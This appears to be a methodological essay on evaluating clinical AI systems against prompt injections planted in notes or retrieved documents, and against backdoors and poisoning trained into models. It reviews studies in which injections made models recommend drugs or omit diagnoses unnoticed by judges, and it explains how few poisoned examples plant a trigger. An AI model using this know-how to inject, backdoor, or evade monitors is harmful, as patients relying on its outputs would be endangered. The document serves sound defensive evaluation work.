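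Even a useless trigger will sometimes produce a low p-value, so testing many triggers makes a false positive more likely. If a tester runs separate tests on 20 useless triggers and accepts any p-value below 0.05, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 20 triggers, the cut-off becomes 0.0025.

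Holm's method also limits the overall chance of a false alarm but misses fewer real effects. It compares the lowest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. With either method, the tester must count every trigger they tested, including those they don't plan to publish.

The main result of the allergy test needs no correction because it combines all four wordings in one comparison. Testing each wording separately adds four tests, each with a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0125. To claim that one wording works better than another, the tester has to compare them directly. It isn't enough that one has a p-value below the cut-off and the other doesn't.

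### When nothing fails, and how many notes to use

A trigger that fails on all 50 test notes may still work on others. The usual margin-of-error formula gives zero here, which understates the uncertainty. A Wilson interval handles such results better, and its 95% upper limit for 0 out of 50 is about 7%. A trigger that works on 7% of notes would still have roughly a 3% chance of failing on all 50.

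Whether 7% is low enough depends on the harm and on how often attackers try. To lower the upper limit to 1%, the tester would need about 380 notes with no successful attacks. Even then, the result would apply only to similar notes and the same trigger. If the system sometimes produces the unwanted output without the trigger, the tester also has to compare the result with the sham notes.

It's better to choose the number of notes before the test. This requires setting the smallest effect worth detecting and estimating how many pairs will be discordant, meaning that only one of the two versions fails. For example, a tester who wants to detect a net effect of 10 percentage points and expects 20% of pairs to be discordant is assuming that 15% of pairs will fail only with the trigger and 5% only with the sham sentence.

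Kotawala cites a formula by Connor for this calculation. A fuller version gives about 155 pairs for 80% power, meaning that if the true effect were 10 points, about 80% of tests this size would detect it at the 0.05 level. Kotawala's simpler version gives about 149. The exact McNemar test is slightly more conservative than the test these formulas assume, so it's sensible to add a few notes.

The number of pairs needed rises quickly if the system is noisier or the effect is smaller. The tester would need about 312 pairs if 40% were discordant, and about 626 to detect an effect of 5 points with 20% discordant. A small trial on the notes set aside for adjustments is worth running, because the first clean run and its repeat give a rough estimate of the noise.

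In the allergy test, 37% of the pairs were discordant. At that rate, a tester with 50 notes for one wording could reliably detect only an effect of about 24 percentage points or more. A non-significant result for one wording therefore wouldn't show that the wording was harmless.

### A change that readers don't notice

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, ran a paired test on 50 real discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV-Note. For each of two tasks, they made a clean version and two versions with different injections. One task was to recommend treatment for high blood pressure, and the injections were meant to make the model favour nifedipine, a common drug for it.

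The main model, Gemma-3-27B, recommended nifedipine in none of the 50 clean answers, 35 of the 50 answers with the weaker injection, and all 50 with the stronger one. In every discordant pair, therefore, only the injected answer recommended the drug. An exact McNemar test on the weaker injection's 35 discordant pairs would give a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

Hauke and colleagues used no sham notes and ran each version only once. These omissions matter less here than they would in the allergy test. The model always chose the most likely next word, which leaves little room for random variation, and a harmless sentence about prescriptions is very unlikely to make a model recommend nifedipine 50 times out of 50. A neutral sentence that mentioned nifedipine would have been a more useful control, because the drug's name alone might have had some effect.

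The other task was to summarise the patient's main health problems. The injections made the model write a short, reassuring summary that left out the diagnoses, abnormal results and medicines. Hauke and colleagues gave the answers to a judge model without the original note or the clean answer. The judge model flagged signs of manipulation in 2 of 50 answers with one injection and 1 of 50 with the other. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers under the same conditions also flagged almost none.

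Whether an attack is detectable depends on whether the reader has a clean answer for comparison. A tester who has both answers can see that the diagnoses in the clean one are missing from the other. Someone who has only the reassuring summary sees a fluent and plausible text, since many patients are in fact doing well. A large divergence in a test therefore doesn't mean that a doctor would notice the attack, and the attack may have worked even if few answers were flagged.

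An added statement can be just as hard to notice. The judge flagged none of the 50 answers produced with the stronger injection, although all of them recommended nifedipine. Nifedipine is an ordinary treatment for high blood pressure, so recommending it isn't suspicious in itself. The weaker injection was easier to notice because the answers often mentioned outside prescribing guidance as a reason for the choice. The judge flagged 12 of those 50 answers, and 11 of the 12 mentioned such guidance.

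The physicians couldn't consult the original letter, which made their task harder than a family doctor's might be. Someone with the letter could find the missing diagnoses by reading it, but people use summaries largely to avoid that. Hauke and colleagues also tried a monitor that turns the model's internal activity into text. It flagged significantly more of Gemma's manipulated cases than the judge did from the answers alone.

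A hospital can make some omissions easier to notice by giving summaries a fixed layout. If every summary must have an allergy line, even a reader who has never seen the clean version can notice an empty one. The line won't help if the model wrongly fills it with "none known", so the tester should count empty and false entries separately. The tester should also ask people who haven't seen the original notes to read some of the outputs.

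## Judging whether the change amounts to clinical harm

In the allergy test, 70 of the 200 triggered summaries left out the patient's allergy. That omission could kill the patient if the family doctor is about to prescribe an antibiotic, but it probably changes nothing if the doctor has known about the allergy for 20 years. A success rate counts both cases the same way, so someone also has to judge how badly each output could hurt the patient. That judgement needs testing too, because judges, whether people or models, often disagree.

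### Following the trigger and endangering the patient

A model can follow an injected instruction without endangering anyone. One type of injection in MPIB, the benchmark by Lee, Jang and Choi, is an instruction to give a drug dose on a single line with no other text. If the model complies and the dose is right, the attack has worked but the patient is no worse off.

Lee, Jang and Choi print a less obvious case. A retrieved study of tuberculosis patients in China found that home visits and phone calls helped people keep taking their medicine. A planted editor's note told clinicians not to rely on these and to watch patients take their doses instead. The answer from a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, repeated this advice, and Lee, Jang and Choi label it a successful and harmful attack. A larger model's answer to the same question described direct observation as the gold standard. The small model's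 answer misreported the evidence, but its advice would put a patient at risk mainly where direct observation isn't available.

A response can also be harmful when the attack fails. Suppose someone with crushing chest pain asks a system what to do, and the retrieved text contains an instruction to play down the symptoms. If the model detects the instruction and refuses to answer, the attack has failed, but the model hasn't told the patient to call an ambulance.

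Some tests are designed so that a successful attack is also clinically harmful. In simulated chats run by Lee, Jun and colleagues, some injections made models recommend contraindicated drugs to pregnant women, according to Asan Medical Center's *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks* (2026). A model that follows such an instruction endangers the patient, so one rate can describe both attack success and harm. For most other triggers, the tester needs a separate rate for each.

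### Grading severity

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tests whether models repeat a harmful next step included in the case they receive. Clinicians sorted each step into one of five World Health Organization harm classes: none, mild, moderate, severe or death. Severe harm, for example, means symptoms that need life-saving or other major treatment and shorten life or cause major lasting damage.

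Those clinicians graded the harmful steps rather than the models' answers, so they had to grade each step only once, however many models the researchers tested. This works well when a trigger promotes one specific action, but it misses harm the attacker didn't plan, such as the loss of a kidney test along with the allergy.

MPIB's judge instead grades each answer from 0 (safe and correct) to 4 (catastrophic clinical failure or direct toxicity). It also classifies the harm as a wrong diagnosis, a treatment error, a downplayed emergency, a contradiction of guidelines or a distortion of evidence. The judge prompt printed in the paper doesn't define the grades, although the published rates depend on how the judge distinguishes between 1, 2 and 3.

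A single grade can also confuse the severity of an outcome with its likelihood. Omitting a penicillin allergy can lead to a patient's death but usually won't, so one reviewer might reasonably grade it 4 and another 1. The rubric should define in advance what the grade measures. For the allergy test, reviewers could grade the worst plausible outcome if the family doctor relied on the summary alone. A summary claiming "no known allergies" would then often get a higher grade than one that doesn't mention allergies, because it gives the doctor a reason not to ask.

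### What MPIB contains

Lee, Jang and Choi built MPIB's 9,697 items from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers. Of these items, 1,226 (13%) contain an injection, 644 in the user's question and 582 in a retrieved document. Another 2,734 are harmless, and 5,737 are borderline, for example because key details are vague. The harmless and borderline items test whether a model or a defence refuses questions it should answer.

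Candidate attack items had to pass six quality gates. These checked that the item was complete, the attack was strong enough, any poisoned document conflicted convincingly with the unpoisoned evidence, the item passed a rule-based check for high-risk clinical terms, the original clinical question was still recognisable, and the item wasn't a duplicate. Attacks that were too weak could go into the borderline group instead.

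A model checked the poisoned documents by scoring them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how misleading and how plausible the conflict was. Only 94 of the 582 retrieved-document items met the strict standard, and the other 488 were included under a looser one. A determined attacker might therefore do better than these results suggest.

One model, Qwen-2.5-72B, sorted the questions, scored the gates and judged the answers. It was also one of the 13 models tested.

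### Successful attacks that rarely cause severe harm

In Lee, Jang and Choi's results, attack success again means a grade of 2 or higher, and clinical harm, their Clinical Harm Event Rate, means a grade of 3 or 4. These are some of the rates without any defence:

| Model | Direct: attack success | Direct: clinical harm | Retrieved: attack success | Retrieved: clinical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
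| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| BioMistral-7B | 98.5% | 94.0% | 59.4% | 39.1% |

With injections in retrieved documents, the last three models have the same attack success rate, but their harm rates range from 1.6% to 39.1%, so judging by attack success rate alone would make them look equally safe.

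Since both rates come from the same grades, the gap between them is the share of answers graded exactly 2. Lee, Jang and Choi suggest that models reading a poisoned document often adopt its framing or citations without giving dangerous advice. That's plausible, especially for the stronger models, but a grade of 2 doesn't show that the model adopted anything. The judge also gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each attack had succeeded. That verdict might have been a better measure of adoption, but the published rates don't use it.

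The questions may explain part of the gap. All the direct injections use MedQA questions, which typically describe a sick patient. All the retrieved-document items use PubMedQA questions, rewritten to ask whether clinicians should recommend something. One asks if they should recommend the intervention described in a paper on whether cytokines, a type of signalling protein, play a role in epilepsy. An answer to that question is unlikely to badly hurt someone. According to Lee, Jang and Choi, leaving out items with conversion problems raised the harm rates by only one percentage point on average, but the remaining items still come from two different kinds of question. MPIB therefore can't show that injections in documents are less dangerous than injections in questions. To compare them, a tester would have to put the same false advice about the same patient in both places.

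Both rates also lack a baseline, because Lee, Jang and Choi calculate them only for items with an injection. A weak medical model may give dangerous answers to some of the same questions even without the injection.

### How few answers are behind each rate

The benchmark has nearly 10,000 items, but each rate in the table is based on only 67 answers for direct injections or 64 for retrieved documents. The paper's appendix confirms these counts, and the percentages in the table are consistent with them.

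Qwen-2.5-7B's harm rate under direct injection was 70.1%, or 47 of 67 answers. The 95% Wilson interval of 58% to 80% includes Qwen-2.5-72B's rate of 65.7%, so this result doesn't show that the models differ. The gap between Qwen-2.5-72B's two rates for retrieved documents is much more certain. It comes from 29 of 64 answers, or 45%, with an interval of 34% to 57%.

Small differences between defences are much less reliable. A system prompt that ranked the hospital's instructions above retrieved text reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's harm rate from 7.8% to 1.6%, or from five harmful answers to one. Even if only those four answers changed, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.125. Lee, Jang and Choi report that a filter for retrieved text raised MedGemma-4B's attack success rate while lowering its harm rate, as evidence that the two rates can move independently. The filter led to one more successful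 attack and two fewer harmful answers.

### Answers that the judge failed to score

MPIB's judge must return its verdict in a fixed, machine-readable format. Lee, Jang and Choi wanted a judge that did this more than 99% of the time, and Qwen-2.5-72B did it for all 150 items they used to select it. But on the injected items in the main test, only 72.8% of its outputs were valid.

They counted every invalid output as unsafe. That may seem suitably cautious, but it counts the judge's failures against the model being tested. These are the possible harm rates for two models under direct injection:

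| Model | Valid scores | Invalid counted as unsafe | Invalid left out | Invalid counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54 of 67 | 70% (47 of 67) | 63% (34 of 54) | 51% (34 of 67) |
| Meditron-7B | 8 of 67 | 99% (66 of 67) | 88% (7 of 8) | 10% (7 of 67) |

Meditron-7B's harm rate is very uncertain. The published 98.5% consists mostly of answers that the judge never scored, and the 88% figure is based on only eight answers, with an interval of 53% to 98%.

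An appendix analysis is labelled "valid-only", but its figures match the last column, so it apparently counts the invalid outputs in the total as safe. Another appendix table does exclude them. The paper's first version, from February 2026, said that the main rates excluded invalid outputs, but it gave the same 98.5% for Meditron-7B, which is impossible with only eight valid scores.

The problem barely affects Qwen-2.5-72B's result for retrieved documents. Only five of its 64 answers counted as harmful, so at most five could have had invalid scores.

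A tester who gets invalid scores should run the judge again on those answers and have a person grade any that still have no valid score. If that would take too long, the tester can publish two rates, one counting the answers with invalid scores as unsafe and the other counting them as safe. The difference equals the share of answers with invalid scores, which is 27 percentage points for MPIB's injected items as a whole.

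### How much depends on the choice of judge

Lee, Jang and Choi compared their results with those of other judge models, which gave far lower harm rates. For attacks through retrieved documents, their ranking of the tested models had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from one alternative judge, but only 0.46 with the ranking from another. A hospital choosing between two models could therefore pick a different one depending on the judge. The three Qwen-2.5 models are among the four with the lowest harm rates for these attacks. Their answers may be less harmful, or the Qwen judge may give lower harm scores to answers that resemble its own.

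Two clinicians also audited the benchmark, and their kappa was 0.62. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By a common convention 0.62 is substantial agreement, but the clinicians still disagreed appreciably about what counts as harm. Lee, Jang and Choi didn't use the audit to calibrate the judge, so it doesn't show how often a clinician would assign grade 2 to a case the judge graded 3.

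Afrasyab's July 2026 study, which tested a prompt meant to curb overconfident answers, shows how much the choice of judge can change the measured size of an effect. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the rate of unsafe answers in the main comparison fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of 24.6 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 5 judging the same answers, the drop was 13.1 points.

Both judges found an improvement, but their agreement across 3,534 answers was low (kappa = 0.19). GPT-5.4-nano labelled 1,147 answers unsafe that Sonnet labelled safe, while the reverse happened only 15 times. The gap also depended on which model wrote the answers. The share labelled unsafe was 54 percentage points higher with GPT-5.4-nano as judge than with Sonnet for Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers, but only about 5 points higher for Grok 4.3's. Changing the judge would therefore change the comparison between models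 as well as the overall unsafe rate.

Afrasyab then had physicians rate answers without knowing the model, the prompt or the judges' verdicts. The physicians could judge 46 of the sampled answers that GPT-5.4-nano had labelled unsafe and Sonnet had labelled safe. The two physicians whose ratings Afrasyab kept rated all 46 safe. In a separate set, which included more cases likely to produce unsafe answers, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. Because there were only six unsafe answers, the confidence interval for the share caught is wide, from 61% to 100%.

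Those error rates can't be used to correct the published results, because the judge's false alarm rate varied between sets of answers. A judge that flagged 45% of safe answers and every unsafe one would flag at least 45% of any set. GPT-5.4-nano flagged only 24.7% of the answers written with the new prompt, so its false alarm rate on those must have been lower. In a trigger test, a judge may also make different errors on sham and triggered outputs, and subtracting one flag rate from the other won't necessarily cancel them.

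### Validating a judge

A judge shouldn't be told which version of the note an output came from. MPIB's judge receives the attack type, the defence in use, the expected safe answer and any retrieved documents. Knowing the attack type may bias the judge towards finding harm, and any injected text in those documents might also influence its verdict.

For the allergy test, the tester can give the judge the output and the clean note, whichever version of the note the summariser read, because the judge could recognise a triggered note from its inserted text. The clean note doesn't contain the harmless sentence or the blood-test order, so the judge might think the summariser made them up. The tester should therefore list both as acceptable additions for every output.

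Clinicians then score a sample of the same outputs under the same conditions, using a written standard. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) shows why the standard matters. Two clinicians scored 100 answers to questions about health records. One required complete agreement with the reference answer, while the other accepted any answer whose core was right. The judge model's kappa was 0.957 with the strict clinician and 0.572 with the lenient one. The researchers had chosen the strict standard in advance, so the higher figure is a fair result. If they had chosen after seeing both figures, they could have made the judge look nearly perfect or fairly mediocre.

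The sample should include outputs from every version and enough harmful ones to estimate how many the judge misses. If a judge catches about 85% of harmful outputs, the tester needs about 50 harmful outputs to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. When only one output in ten is harmful, a random sample would have to contain about 500. It's quicker to include extra outputs from the versions most likely to cause harm, as Afrasyab did. The tester shouldn't use the judge's verdicts to select them, because that would distort the error rates. Clinicians also need a "cannot judge" option for outputs that are cut off or garbled.

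The results should include a confusion matrix, which counts the harmful outputs that the judge caught and missed, and the safe ones that it flagged and passed. Kappa alone can hide very different judges. In this invented example, clinicians consider 10 of 100 outputs harmful:

| | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 80 | 85% | 0.32 |
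| Judge B | 10 | 0 | 27 | 63 | 73% | 0.32 |

Judge A agrees with the clinicians more often but misses half the harmful outputs. Judge B is better for screening if someone has time to read the 37 outputs it flags.

Published studies have similar problems. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of mental-health conversations, a judge model agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of the items, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), judge models missed 15% to 23% of the chatbot behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

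Some studies count two grades as agreeing if they are no more than one step apart. By this measure, the judge models in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of health assistants for patients, agreed with clinicians 79% to 93% of the time, with the lowest figure for clinical safety. The measure would be of little use on MPIB's scale, because a judge that graded every 3 as a 2 could still agree perfectly while missing every grade 3 harm event.

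Finally, a second judge, preferably from a different company, should score the same outputs. If the two judges disagree about the size of an effect, clinicians can read the outputs that the judges scored differently, and the tester should publish both results.

A judge may also score an unhelpful answer as safe, which is another reason to count refusals separately. In Afrasyab's study, the prompt that reduced unsafe answers also cut correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3% in cases with complete information. GPT-5.5's rate fell by only 2 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 75% to 17%. The exact figures are uncertain because a single judge model scored these diagnoses and no clinician checked them.

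### Withholding the attack text

In MPIB's public files, a placeholder replaces the attack text in every poisoned document. Researchers can get the missing text, called the payload, by agreeing not to redistribute it, and a script puts it back. Approval is automatic, so this wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but it prevents people from copying a ready-made collection of attacks from the public files and may keep the text out of some models' training data.

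Someone with only the public files can't repeat the retrieved-document tests or check whether the planted advice is dangerous. The tuberculosis example suggests that such checks are worthwhile. Automatic approval keeps this drawback small, and the arrangement seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary wordings that anyone could write.

Tighter control is easier to justify when a trigger works reliably on a product that hospitals use. The tester could then tell the supplier first and give the trigger's wording only to researchers who need to repeat the test. The tester can still publish the grades, the judge's prompt and a hash of each trigger.

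## Testing triggers that were trained into the model

A backdoor test measures how a model reacts to a trigger that someone has trained it to recognise, whereas the allergy test measures how an ordinary summariser reacts to a sentence that anyone could write. The tester usually has to plant the backdoor, and must then show that the training caused the response and that the trigger wouldn't have had the same effect on a model without the backdoor.

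### How training creates a backdoor

As with the backdoored mortality classifiers, a model learns a backdoor from training examples that pair a trigger with the attacker's chosen answer. The other examples are unaltered, so the model also learns its normal task.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes training a trigger into a small language model that answers simple questions. The model has learned to correct users' mistakes, so when a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, it answers Lima. In a fraction of the training examples, a short phrase comes before the question and the target answer agrees with the user's mistake. After training, the model agrees with mistaken users when the phrase is present. It still corrects most users otherwise, and its accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%.

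Training a trigger into a model may take very few altered examples. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) tests counselling models built on two small open models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The researchers altered fewer than 0.6% of the dialogue rounds, yet the models reliably learned to name a specific antidepressant in response to the trigger. This small share is probably enough because the trigger never appears in a normal conversation, so the altered examples don't contradict the others and the model can learn both behaviours.

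In that study, a reply counts as a success only if it names a particular antidepressant. General references to medication or professional help don't count, which is sensible because an untampered counselling model might well suggest seeing a doctor about medication.

### The four results a test needs

To show that a backdoor causes a response, a tester needs to run the backdoored model and a second model without the backdoor on both clean and triggered notes.

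In a hypothetical test, a tester trains two classifiers on the same notes, but plants a backdoor in one of them to make it predict "will survive". The tester then runs both on 200 new notes about patients who died in hospital. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly predicts survival.

| | Clean notes | Triggered notes |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered model | 40% | 42% |
| Tampered model | 41% | 93% |

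The trigger adds 52 percentage points in the tampered model and 2 in the untampered one, so the backdoor accounts for about 50 points. Each of the four results is needed to rule out a particular mistake.

| Missing result | Possible mistake |
|---|---|
| Untampered model, clean notes | Overlooking that the tampering made the model worse at its normal job, which its owner might notice |
| Untampered model, triggered notes | Crediting the backdoor with an effect that the same text would have on any model |
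| Tampered model, clean notes | Mistaking a model that predicts survival for almost everyone for one that responds to the trigger |
| Tampered model, triggered notes | Assuming that the backdoor works when the training may have failed to create one |

It's easy to forget to run the untampered model on triggered notes. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models*, a review of prompting methods, illustrates backdoor attacks with the other three combinations of model and input. *Poisoning the Genome*, a study of models trained on DNA sequences, covers all four by scoring the untampered and poisoned models with and without the trigger.

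*BadToken* (2025) shows why the tampered model's results on clean inputs are useful. It describes a model that reads chest X-rays and adds a malicious suggestion when the image has a mark that often identifies the left side, typically an "L". The attack succeeded on 98% of images with the trigger, and the malicious suggestion also appeared on 2% of those without it. That 2% was one image out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. A trained trigger that closely resembles the marks hospitals already use could also go off by accident far more often.

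Sham notes are useful here too. If the trigger is a meaningless string, the sham note should contain a different meaningless string of the same length. A tampered model that reacts to both has learned to respond to odd strings in general, and ordinary typing errors might trigger the same response.

### Which notes count towards the success rate

The 2024 study by Lyu and colleagues used four small BERT-type classifiers to predict death in hospital from notes written in the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used such small models, but it still shows how hard a backdoor's success rate can be to interpret.

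| Model | Attack success, tampered, triggered notes | AUC, tampered, clean notes | AUC, untampered, clean notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | 91% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| BioRoberta | 91% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| BioBERT | 90% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| BERT | 88% | 0.76 | 0.77 |

There is no success rate for the untampered models. The clean-note results can't substitute for one, because an AUC doesn't measure how often a model predicts a particular outcome. The table also doesn't show whether the attacker's chosen answer was "alive" or "death".

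Which notes count toward the attack success rate matters because 2,748 of the 3,107 hospital stays in the test set, or 88%, ended with the patient alive. If the attacker's target is "alive" and every note counts, a model that always predicts "alive" has an attack success rate of 100% even without a backdoor.

In a separate experiment with ClinicalBERT, Lyu and colleagues trained two backdoors, one towards each answer, and both had a success rate of 0.903. The meaning of that figure depends on which notes they counted.

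| Attacker's chosen answer | If all 3,107 notes counted | If only notes with the other outcome counted |
|---|---|---|
| "Alive" | As few as 58 of the 359 patients who died got the wrong answer (16%) | About 324 of 359 did (90%) |
| "Death" | At least 2,447 of the 2,748 survivors got the wrong answer (89%) | About 2,481 of 2,748 did (90%) |

Under the first reading, the result for "alive" would be almost worthless as evidence, because an ordinary classifier could easily miss 58 deaths without any trigger. Lyu and colleagues describe a successful attack as one that deceives the model into a wrong prediction, which suggests that they counted only patients who had died. But they never say that they excluded the survivors.

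The result for "death" is convincing either way. The tampered model was right about 89.1% of the clean notes, so it can't have wrongly predicted death for more than about 12% of survivors. With the trigger, it wrongly predicted death for at least 89% of them. Without results from an untampered model, a reader can't completely rule out that the string alone had this effect, but a few meaningless letters would be very unlikely to make an ordinary classifier predict death for nine out of ten survivors.

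The evidence that the backdoor left normal performance nearly unchanged is less consistent. The table supports this claim, since no model's AUC moved by more than 0.03. The accuracy figures from the ClinicalBERT experiment, 89.5% and 89.1%, add little because always answering "alive" gives 88.4%. In a further analysis, the AUC on clean data was 0.75 for the model backdoored towards "alive" and 0.91 for the one backdoored towards "death". Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap to the direction of the attack. But the untampered ClinicalBERT had an AUC of 0.79, and there is no obvious reason why a backdoor would raise it to 0.91. Anyone repeating the study should check that every figure comes from the same notes.

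An earlier study uses a clearer counting rule. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) attacked models that predict death from measurements instead of notes. They used data on 21,139 MIMIC-III patients, with 17 measurements, such as temperature and oxygen saturation, over the first 48 hours of intensive care. The trigger was a pattern of small changes to these measurements, designed to resemble natural variation. They did not fill in missing values, because doing so might have revealed the attack.

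They altered between 1% and 5% of the training data and tested three types of model, repeating each experiment five times with a new random trigger each time. The strongest triggers succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, and results were similar whether the target was death or survival. They tested the trigger only on patients whose true outcome differed from the target, so correct predictions couldn't inflate the success rate.

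In their text, Joe and colleagues give the untampered models' results only on clean data, not on data with the trigger. The attack worked better when they altered more of the training data, which partly makes up for the missing comparison. If the trigger had the same effect on any model, the amount of altered data shouldn't matter. Their method requires changing the recorded measurements, so it wouldn't suit an attacker who can only write in a note.

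### Giving the comparison model the same training

A tampered model should be compared with a model that had the same training without the tampering. Training can greatly change a model's answers even when none of the examples have been tampered with, so a comparison with the original model would mix the effects of the tampering with those of the training.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* included this control. The researchers used GPT-4 to shorten 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, then used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. They compared malicious prompts with malicious fine-tuning, which is further training on examples with harmful answers. They also fine-tuned each model on normal answers. The table shows how often four of the models recommended a Covid-19 vaccine.

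| Model | Original | Malicious prompt | Normal fine-tuning | Malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 6% | 99.5% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 4% | 99.5% | 2% |
| Llama-2 13B | 26% | 0% | 94% | 2% |
| Llama-2 70B | 8% | 0.5% | 87% | 2% |

The original Llama-2 70B rarely recommended the vaccine, so comparing it with the maliciously trained version would suggest that the attack changed the recommendation rate by only about 5 percentage points. The difference between the maliciously and normally trained versions is 84 points. The normal answers in the training data came from GPT-4, which recommended the vaccine for every test patient, so normal training had made the Llama model much more like GPT-4.

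Malicious prompts and malicious fine-tuning were about equally effective on most models. GPT-4o recommended a dangerous drug combination for 61% of patients with the malicious prompt and 60% after malicious fine-tuning, compared with 1% or less without either. A hospital could notice a malicious prompt by reading the model's standing instructions, if its supplier discloses them, but it can't read the model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training) in the same way.

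These fine-tuned models had no secret trigger. They gave bad advice whenever someone asked them to do the task, so a hospital could catch them by checking ordinary outputs. They also needed a much larger share of harmful examples than the counselling models. For X-ray and CT recommendations, the effect kept growing until about 75% of the training examples were harmful. This makes sense because harmful and normal examples teach the model opposite answers to the same question when there is no trigger to tell them apart.

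General medical tests might not reveal the tampering. The researchers considered the tampered and normally trained versions of GPT-4o about equally good on three sets of medical questions, although some of the gaps are too large to dismiss as chance. On one set, the model trained to discourage vaccination scored 69.9%, while its normally trained counterpart scored 73.6%. But a hospital would have trouble interpreting the 69.9% without the counterpart's score to compare it with.

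### Tampering that needs no trigger

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues use "trigger word" to mean the wrong term that they want in the answer, such as an unsuitable drug. Nobody inserts this word into a note as a trigger, so their study belongs with those on corrupted models in general.

They started with BioGPT, a small biomedical model, and trained a version of it on 65,000 breast cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic. They then tampered with both versions, either by training them on answers that included the wrong term or by directly editing the model's association between a condition and its treatment. They tested the models on 1,936 question-answer pairs, expanded from 44 by adding synonyms.

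The models trained on the altered answers used the wrong terms far more often than the clean models did. Das and colleagues show this only in a chart, whose values they describe as percentages. The scale goes up to 250, so the values are probably counts, and a reader can't work out a success rate from them.

They also conclude that standard measures can hardly distinguish the tampered models' answers from clean ones, but their own ROUGE results cast doubt on this. ROUGE, a score for how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, was 1.00 for the clean model trained on the notes, 0.73 after training on altered answers, and 0.31 after direct editing.

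In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) corrupted models' general training text instead of their later medical training. They replaced 0.001% of The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on common medical benchmarks.

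They also developed a filter that checks a model's statements against a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct, so these figures imply that about 20% of the flags were false alarms. That share would probably be larger in a hospital where harmful statements are rarer.

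Someone with access to a finished model can attack it without corrupting any training text. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) edited about 1% of a model's weights to insert false medical facts. On 1,025 such facts, the edits made the false version more likely, even when the researchers reworded the prompt.

The attacks in all three studies have no trigger to add or remove, so asking a clean model and a tampered model the same questions is enough for a valid comparison. A test that inserts text into notes would miss these attacks unless the clean notes happened to include a question about the false fact.

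### What a planted backdoor shows about a detector

A tester who plants backdoors knows which models have them, and so can check whether a detection method works. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes two detection methods. One looks for words that dominate a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each word affects the processing of the others. The other feeds the model many possible triggers and looks for abnormally low confidence in the correct answer. Lyu tested both methods on clean models and on models with planted backdoors.

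Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 of 100 clean ones. These results are useful, but half the models in the test had backdoors only because the tester put them there. If 10 of 10,000 models in public use had backdoors, the same detector would find about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 500 clean models.

Running the detector on public models wouldn't show how common backdoors are either. If it had raised 5 false alarms in 100 clean models, the tester would expect about 50 in 1,000 public models. If it then flagged 60, the tester might conclude that roughly 1% had backdoors. But 5 false alarms in 100 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of anywhere from 2% to 11%, so all 60 flags could be false alarms.

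A more basic problem is that the 90% applies only to backdoors like the planted ones. Real attackers may use other methods, perhaps ones designed to evade that detector. Lyu also developed a training method that makes parts of a model concentrate on the trigger, as in the attack on the mortality classifiers. Average attention patterns didn't easily distinguish models trained this way from clean ones. A detector should therefore be tested on backdoors that other people made with methods its developers didn't know about.

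A high attack success rate also doesn't measure how often anyone attempts such an attack, and it may not come from clinical data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* gives success rates of 60% to 80% for language models used in clinical documentation and diagnosis, but those rates come from laboratory tests on standard language datasets.

### Why a failed search doesn't clear a model

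A hospital with a ready-made classifier might try thousands of strings and find that none changes the predictions. A computer could test all 456,976 possible four-letter strings on a few notes each. But a vocabulary of 20,000 words gives 8 trillion possible three-word phrases, and testing them all at a million a day would take about 22,000 years.

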